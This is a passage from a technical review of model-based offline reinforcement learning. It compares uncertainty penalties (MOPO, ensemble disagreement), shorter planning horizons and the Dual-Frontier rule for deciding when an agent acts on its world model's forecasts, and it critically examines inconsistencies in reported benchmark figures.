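Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, leave the forecast alone and charge the agent for relying on it. Their algorithm is as follows:

1. Train an ensemble on the recordings, in which each network predicts the average and the spread of the next state and reward.
2. Start from recorded states and simulate a few steps under the current decision rule.
3. From each simulated reward, subtract λ times a measure of the model's uncertainty at that state and action.
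4. Train the decision rule on recorded and simulated experience, treating the reduced rewards as real, and return to step 2.

The argument for this starts from an exact formula for how much the model overrates a decision rule. When the rule is followed in the model, each step has an error, which is the average value of the next state under the model minus its average value under the true dynamics. The discounted sum of these errors is the amount by which the model overrates the rule. If the penalty is at least as large as the error at every step, the penalised total can never exceed the true total, so an agent that maximises it is maximising a safe underestimate.

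The true value function is unknown, so Yu and colleagues replace it with the largest range it could have. This makes the penalty independent of the goal but very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, values can range from 0 to 20. A model that misjudges the chance of a slip by 0.1 then incurs a penalty of 0.95 × 20 × 0.1 = 1.9, which is more than the maximum reward for a single step.

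The working version is therefore looser. The designer tunes λ and measures uncertainty as the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure has no guarantee. It can fail completely with the overloaded motor. Every recorded movement equals its command exactly, so all the networks may learn this rule and predict no spread. The penalty for a command of 10 would then be zero.

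You et al. suggest penalising distance from the recorded data instead. Suppose the planner minimises the remaining distance plus λ times the amount by which its command exceeds 5. Any λ above 1 then makes it choose 5. But the penalty would keep the command at 5 even if the arm's motor worked perfectly up to 10.

On the same kind of robot recordings, MOPO's penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 data sets and lowered it from 56 to 24 on the other. Yu and colleagues also changed the goal, giving recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run new rewards for jumping. The agent scored 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it. When the new goal was for a simulated ant to run at an angle of 30 degrees, the agent scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. A penalty that doesn't depend on the goal suits such changes because the dynamics model can stay the same, whereas RAMBO would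 have to retrain its model for each goal.

MOReL, published by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues in the same year, ends a simulated run when uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO's agent, by contrast, can cross an uncertain region if the reward beyond it is large enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the reward penalty to physical robots. Its method trains the world model on the model's own successive predictions and changes the decision rule only in small steps.

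### A worst-case forecast as a penalty on variance

A worst-case forecast and a penalty on the reward can amount to almost the same thing. Under exponential tilting, the worst-case value is −θ ln E exp(−v/θ), where v is the value of the outcome. Let v have mean m and variance s². If v − m is usually small compared with θ, then

exp(−(v − m)/θ) ≈ 1 − (v − m)/θ + (v − m)²/(2θ²)

The middle term averages to zero, so the average of the right-hand side is 1 + s²/(2θ²). The logarithm of this is about s²/(2θ²), which gives

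worst-case value ≈ m − s²/(2θ)

This is exact if v has a normal distribution. We can use the cup that slips with probability 0.1 to see how accurate it is for other distributions. The variance is 9 whether holding the cup is worth 10 and dropping it is worth 0, or the other way around.

| Task | θ | Mean value | Exact worst-case value | Mean minus variance/(2θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the cup | 50 | 9 | 8.91 | 8.91 |
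| Hold the cup | 20 | 9 | 8.74 | 8.78 |
| Hold the cup | 5 | 9 | 7.53 | 8.10 |
| Drop the cup | 5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Drop the cup | 2 | 1 | 0.21 | −1.25 |

The two agree when distrust is mild. When distrust is stronger, the approximation is too high if the rare outcome is bad and too low if it is good. In the last row the approximation falls below zero, although no possible outcome is worse than zero.

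A mildly distrustful planner can keep the ordinary forecast and subtract γs²/(2θ) from the reward at each step, where s² is the variance of the next state's value. This penalty depends on the goal, as the worst-case forecast does, so moving the distrust to the reward still requires knowing the goal, unless the designer accepts a cruder penalty.

Disagreement among an ensemble's predictions of the next state is one such cruder penalty. Unlike s², it measures uncertainty about the state rather than about the state's cost. In the running example with c = 1, the next state has a variance of 1 wherever the arm is, but its cost, Px², has a variance of about 143 when the forecast is 4 and about 4 when the forecast is 0. An ensemble that disagreed about the curtain behind the cup would also trigger a penalty, even if the curtain had no effect on the task.

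Disagreement also leaves out any randomness that all the networks predict. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one network gives the cup a 0.05 chance of slipping and another gives it 0.15, so their expected values are 9.5 and 8.5. The disagreement between them adds 0.25 to the variance of the value, and the randomness within each network adds 8.75 on average. With θ = 5, the penalty is 0.025 for the disagreement alone and 0.9 for the whole variance. An agent that penalises only disagreement about value therefore distrusts its prior over models but still assumes that one of the models is right.

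Papers often treat these measures as interchangeable. Bista describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as ensemble disagreement, but the MOPO paper used the spread that individual networks predict. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that in 2022 Lu and colleagues tried several ensemble-based measures in MOPO. None of these measures can detect an error that all the networks share.

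### Testing disagreement as a warning signal

A penalty on disagreement protects an agent only if the networks disagree where the danger is. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a workshop paper, tested this with a simulated robot crossing an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measured distances with 32 laser beams (lidar) and could not see everything around it. Its planner compared 50 sequences of ten movements and minimised the distance to the goal plus λ times a warning signal. The four signals tested were the disagreement among three networks, the output of a network trained on past collisions, the predicted time to a collision, and the shortest predicted lidar distance.

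| λ | Disagreement | Collision network | Time to collision | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

The percentages are the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision. Penalising disagreement appears to have made the robot less safe. Wang attributes this to the penalty steering the robot towards places where its model predicts well, which in a narrow corridor may be close to an obstacle.

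Wang also used *AUC* to measure how well each signal separated dangerous states from safe ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Disagreement scored 0.60, the collision network 0.97 and the shortest distance 1.00. The perfect score is expected, because a collision is by definition a distance of zero.

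Wang calls disagreement "anti-correlated with safety", but its correlation with danger was only 0.108, so the signal was nearly uninformative. The rise from 26% to 34% is about 1.8 standard errors if the episodes are independent, so it is less certain than the failure to reduce collisions. Wang limits the claim to partly observed settings with abrupt costs and says that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly where the agent sees everything and the dynamics are smooth.

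The better signals still rely on the world model, since the planner has to predict lidar distances along each candidate path. They succeed because they use the model to predict something that matters to the task.

A driving study may explain the weakness of disagreement. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a world model on 96,000 frames of expert driving in a simulator, and a small network to detect obstacles ahead from the model's internal state. While the model was receiving camera images, this detector had an AUC of 0.85. When the model predicted ahead without new images, the AUC fell to 0.79 after one step and 0.71 after 15, which means the internal state became a less reliable guide to whether there was an obstacle.

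Disagreement among the model's five prediction networks did not reveal this. When used to detect obstacles, it had an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, where 0.5 is chance. The networks agreed because the obstacle disappeared from all their predictions in the same way. The car avoided none of nine obstacles without the obstacle positions supplied by the simulator and the avoidance mechanisms that relied on them.

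This was a case study of one trained model. The detector had learned from states based on real images, so part of its decline may come from unfamiliar inputs. Kwon and colleagues also gave disagreement a small reward, to encourage the car to seek information, so they didn't test a penalty. But a signal at chance level can't steer the car away from obstacles, whatever the value of λ.

### In how far ahead the planner looks

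A planner can also rely on its model for fewer steps. RAMBO and MOPO already do this, with a technique from MBPO, a method that Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019. *Deep autoregressive density nets* describes MOPO as a single round of MBPO. The original method repeats these steps:

1. Train the model on all the real experience so far.
2. Pick a real state from that experience and simulate k steps from it under the current decision rule.
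3. Update the decision rule and its value function on real and simulated experience together.
4. Use the rule in the real environment, add what happens to the data, and start again.

Each simulation begins at a real state, so errors build up for only k steps, and the value function estimates the rewards after that. RAMBO used two or five steps, and its results were sensitive to the choice. The model's errors can still affect the value estimates, because the value function learns partly from simulated experience.

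In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues studied a related remedy, which is to plan with a discount factor lower than the true one when the model comes from limited data. This can help a lot because errors grow quickly with the length of the plan. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability at each step, the error in the predicted total reward over H steps is at most εH(H − 1)/2. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.06 for 4 steps, 0.66 for 12 and 12.25 for 50.

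A shorter horizon makes the planner ignore distant predictions rather than expect them to be bad. In the running example, a short-horizon planner that counts only the cost of the next movement and the next state has a gain of 0.438. The ordinary planner has a gain of 0.525, and the robust planner, which uses Hansen and Sargent's distrust, has a gain of 0.613. If the true coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.9, the expected total cost from a state of 10 with c = 1 is 316 for the short-horizon planner, 268 for the ordinary one and 243 for the robust one. Here shortening the horizon makes the agent more vulnerable to the error it most needs to guard against. It also doesn't help with the overloaded motor, where the model is already wrong after one step.

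A planner might instead look far ahead but use an estimate of how much less reliable its later predictions are. Zhu and colleagues mention 2026 work by Shenghua Wan and colleagues, who train world models with uncertainty estimates calibrated to the horizon.

### Failures that don't reveal their cause

When an agent with a world model fails, a designer would like to know whether to improve the planner or the model. Zhu and colleagues, whose paper is under review, split the agent's loss into two parts:

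- **The planner's share** is how far the agent would fall short of the best result even if its planner had a perfect model.
- **The model's share** is the difference between what the planner would achieve with a perfect model and what it achieves with the actual one. This can be negative, because a wrong model can lead a limited planner to a good action by accident.

They prove that nobody can work out these shares just by watching the agent. Suppose a robot can pinch, scoop or use suction to lift a cup, and a successful lift is worth 10. Suction always works, but the model predicts that every method fails. The planner compares only pinching and scooping, and chooses pinching if they look equally good. The robot therefore pinches, and fails, every time.

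If scooping also always works, a perfect model would have led this planner to scoop, so the whole loss of 10 is due to the model. If scooping never works, the planner would have failed even with a perfect model, because it never considers suction, so the whole loss is due to the planner. If scooping works some of the time, each is responsible for part of the loss. The robot's record is the same in all three cases.

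An observer who knows the planner, the model and an unlimited record of failures therefore cannot do better than guess that the planner's share is 5, which may be wrong by 5. The model is perfectly accurate about the action the robot takes, but the observer lacks information about scooping, which repeated trials of scooping would supply. In a simulated test with 400 pairs of worlds that differed only in one untried action, targeted trials raised attribution accuracy from 50% to 100%.

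### In the decision whether to act on the forecast

Because failures don't show where the fault lies, Zhu and colleagues' method, Dual-Frontier, asks something narrower before each decision. It compares the action that the model recommends with a reference action, such as what the agent would do without the model, and computes

margin = predicted gain − bound on the model's error − allowance for simulation error

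The agent follows the recommendation only if the margin is positive. If the predicted gain is larger than the simulation allowance but the margin isn't positive, the agent takes the reference action and collects evidence about that comparison. For example, if the predicted gain is 2 and the simulation allowance is 0.5, the agent follows the recommendation when the bound on the model's error is 1.2 and tests further when the bound is 1.8.

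The bound concerns the error in the difference in value between two actions. A model that overrates every action by 3 makes no error in this difference, so it can still be useful. MOPO's penalty does not account for this.

In the practical version, the bound comes from past cases:

1. Collect comparisons in which the true gain is known.
2. In each one, measure how far the model's error exceeded a rough uncertainty score.
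3. Sort these excesses. With 99 comparisons and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest.
4. In a new comparison, add this number to the uncertainty score to get the bound.

The bound then holds with at least 90% probability, as long as the new comparison comes from the same source as the old ones. If the old comparisons were of actions the planner recommended, they already include its tendency to pick overrated actions. But a planner that later searches more widely would need a new calibration. With the overloaded motor, past comparisons for commands up to 5 show no errors, so the bound for a command of 10 could be zero, and the agent would choose that command.

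The 90% also applies to all comparisons taken together, not specifically to those the agent acts on. If the agent follows the model in 20% of cases, up to half of those decisions could be harmful without violating the guarantee.

A stricter version uses real trials to bound the model's error for every action in every state. It would reject the command of 10 until someone had tested it. With 95% probability, its error bounds hold in every later comparison, even if the planner chooses the comparisons after seeing the trials. This protection requires a lot of data. For a four-step task with 16 states, four actions and rewards of at most 1 per step, Zhu and colleagues' formula requires about 5,650 trials of each action in each state, or some 360,000 in all, to certify every gain of 1 with a perfectly accurate model. Certifying gains half as large takes four times as many trials. Zhu and colleagues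 report that the strict rule may never accept a recommendation when there are few trials.

In small simulated worlds, following every predicted improvement led to harmful uses of the model in 5.1% of 11,520 requests. A rule of this kind reduced that to 0.3%.

### Results on tool use

Zhu and colleagues also applied the practical version to language-model agents that call software tools and must choose the right function and arguments. The agent first wrote a call. Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model that predicts the results of actions, then proposed a revision, and a rule determined whether the revision was accepted. The table gives average success over three benchmarks for two agents, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

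| Rule | Success, Llama | Success, Qwen3 | Revisions accepted, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 63.5% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Always revise | 50.8% | 50.7% | 100% |
| Revise if the model is confident | 68.7% | 72.5% | 99.3% |
| Revise if repeated outputs agree | 80.1% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Revise if predicted risk is low ("pessimistic") | 75.6% | 76.6% | 82.5% |
| Revise if the predicted gain is positive | 84.6% | 85.8% | not reported |
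| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% | 57.6% |

The agent did worse when it always trusted the world model than when it had none. Most of Dual-Frontier's reported improvement over the unaided agent came from checking that the predicted gain was positive. The two error terms added about seven points for Llama and six for Qwen3.

The comparison with the other rules is uneven because Dual-Frontier used labelled answers from 20% of each benchmark to set its error bound, whereas the confidence, agreement and pessimistic rules had fixed thresholds. The pessimistic rule is also only a cut-off on one risk score, so its result is weak evidence about methods such as RAMBO and MOPO.

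Some of the figures also contradict each other. Every rule chooses between the same two calls for each request, so a rule can differ from "always revise" only when it rejects a revision. For Llama, the confidence rule accepts 99.3% of revisions, so it can score at most 0.7 points higher than always revising, but the reported difference is 17.9 points. The pessimistic rule accepts 82.5% of revisions and could succeed in at most 68.3% of cases, but its reported success is 75.6%. Dual-Frontier's results have the same problem on BFCL v4, one of the three benchmarks. For Llama, always revising succeeded there in 22.5% of cases and Dual-Frontier accepted 55.6% of revisions, so Dual-Frontier could succeed in at most 66.9%, but its reported success is 78.1%. The Qwen3 figures for that benchmark conflict in the same way. Until the researchers explain these discrepancies, the size of Dual-Frontier's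 improvement and its lead over the other rules remain uncertain.
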